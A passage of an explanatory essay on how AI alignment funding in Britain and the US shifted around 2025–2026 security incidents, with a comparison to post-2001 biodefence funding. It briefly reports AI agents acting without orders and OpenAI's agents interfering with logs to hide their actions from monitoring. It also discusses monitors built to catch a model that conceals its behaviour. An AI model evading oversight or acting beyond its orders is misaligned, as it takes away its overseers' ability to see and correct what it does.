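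After it was renamed, the institute also launched an alignment fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million (Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). In the UK government's announcement, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen 60 projects in eight countries (the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The money came from several governments, foundations and AI companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

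Britain's use of the word "security" did not mean that it dropped alignment, but its alignment fund later stalled. In February ministers promised a second round for that summer. By August the institute had closed applications and written on the website of *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The Hugging Face break-in happened that summer, so a link between incidents and alignment funding should have been easiest to see then.

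The American centre had less money to lose. Congress had allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, and the new mandate directed it towards hacking and weapons. Yet a week before Britain launched the Alignment Project, the White House called for similar research in a plan that covered interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and methods of controlling AI. One reason it gave was that armed forces can't rely on systems that behave unpredictably. Alignment thus entered American security policy without a disaster, as a way to make AI obedient.

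### New money in 2026

The largest known alignment grant of 2026 went to Resolution, a non-profit founded in June. Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, promised it $160 million, which its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant is meant to put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the leading AI companies. The grant became public around 10 July, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident can't explain it. The Mythos announcement came earlier, in April, but the stated reason for the grant was the pace of the companies' work rather than any event.

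Redwood Research, one of two outside organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate its agents, also had its funding before the incident. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the non-profit runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant made the investigation possible, whereas the optimists expect incidents to lead to funding.

In October the British government announced new spending on AI risks ahead of its Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out these amounts:

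| Purpose | New money |
|---|---|
| Using AI to detect biological threats, and developing medical countermeasures | £165 million |
| AI tools for cyber defence and for finding software flaws | £130 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |

The institute's £120 million increase is half the size of its whole four-year settlement from 2025, but only 29% of the £415 million in the table. The institute will use some of it to test whether models help hackers and terrorists, so alignment's share of the £415 million is somewhere between zero and 29%. At October's exchange rate, the increase was almost exactly the size of Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution.

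The Treasury said the package was needed to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses from "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", and that growth would follow if firms felt safe adopting AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected it to the security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer. The timing makes some connection likely. If there was one, incidents in which AI agents acted without orders helped produce a package that mostly pays for protection against people and pathogens.

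A month later, the emphasis in speeches had changed. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of systems that could soon improve themselves without human direction. He also discussed a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, whose speed suggested that the attackers had used AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the Budget as putting another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The prime minister therefore still raised loss of control after a suspected misuse attack, although the immediate orders after the attack were for an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences.

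AI companies' own spending is harder to compare. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, says the company invests heavily in alignment and safety research. Resolution's wish to catch up with the companies suggests that they spend far more than outside researchers. Their gifts to others seem to favour biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project was £5.6 million. But credits cost a company less than their face value, and the laboratory may never use them all.

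Philanthropic money may depend more on share prices than on incidents. Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, for all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies being examined. So a misuse disaster could reduce alignment funding while making donors more worried. If the grid attack halved the value of the company whose model the extremists used, employees who had planned to give away their shares would have half as much to give. But demand for AI defences could raise other AI companies' share prices, so the net effect is hard to guess.

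### Research that serves both purposes

Showing that a disaster diverted money from alignment requires distinguishing alignment research from defence against misuse, and some projects are both. For instance, a monitoring system that raises an alarm when an AI agent tries to steal a password works whether or not a criminal gave the order. Interpretability can also serve both purposes, since a method that reveals what a model is planning could expose either a hidden goal or a user's harmful request. The UK government has funded the two together through a £5 million programme for preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure.

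A funder can therefore relabel a project without changing the work. Suppose a university has £1 million to build the monitoring system, and its funder lists the project under alignment. After the grid attack, the funder moves it to cyber defence because ministers want to see action on hackers. Alignment funding has fallen by £1 million on paper, but the same people are writing the same software. NIAID did something similar. Before 2003, it paid for much of its research on anthrax and plague from general microbiology funds. When it moved those studies to the biodefence budget, part of the apparent boom in biodefence was existing work under a new label, and the move freed general funds for other grants.

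The overlap is only partial, however, because the two kinds of monitor need different tests. A monitor for catching criminals succeeds if it spots known hacking methods and stolen accounts. A monitor for misaligned AI also has to catch a model that knows someone is watching and hides what it is doing, as OpenAI's agents did when they interfered with logs. A funder that wanted both could add the extra tests at modest cost, but a cybersecurity agency in a hurry would have little reason to ask for them.

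Other alignment research has no obvious use against attackers. Resolution aims to find methods that give much higher confidence that a model has the right aims, or evidence of why this is so hard. That work would offer little to an electricity company the week after a blackout. In the microbiologists' disputed figures, the biggest fall was in grants for research on model microbes, the work furthest from any weapon. If AI funding followed the same pattern, monitoring would do well after a misuse disaster, and more theoretical alignment research would be the most exposed to cuts.

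Researchers are also harder to share between fields than software is. NIAID didn't deny that scientists were moving into biodefence, but said they were still adding to knowledge of infectious disease. Alfred Sommer, a public health dean whom Birmingham quotes, expected the money to attract many newcomers. He thought most would contribute little and drift away, but a few good ones would stay. The funding could also miss obvious experts. Reviewers turned down Ariella Rosengard, one of only two researchers in the United States known to have worked on a true smallpox protein before the attacks.

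Alignment has fewer experienced researchers than microbiology had in 2001, and its funders already treat hiring as a limit. Resolution, for example, will receive $52 million of its $160 million only if it recruits well and needs the computing power. If security agencies and electricity companies hired many alignment researchers after the grid attack, alignment budgets could rise in the same year that the number of people working on alignment fell.
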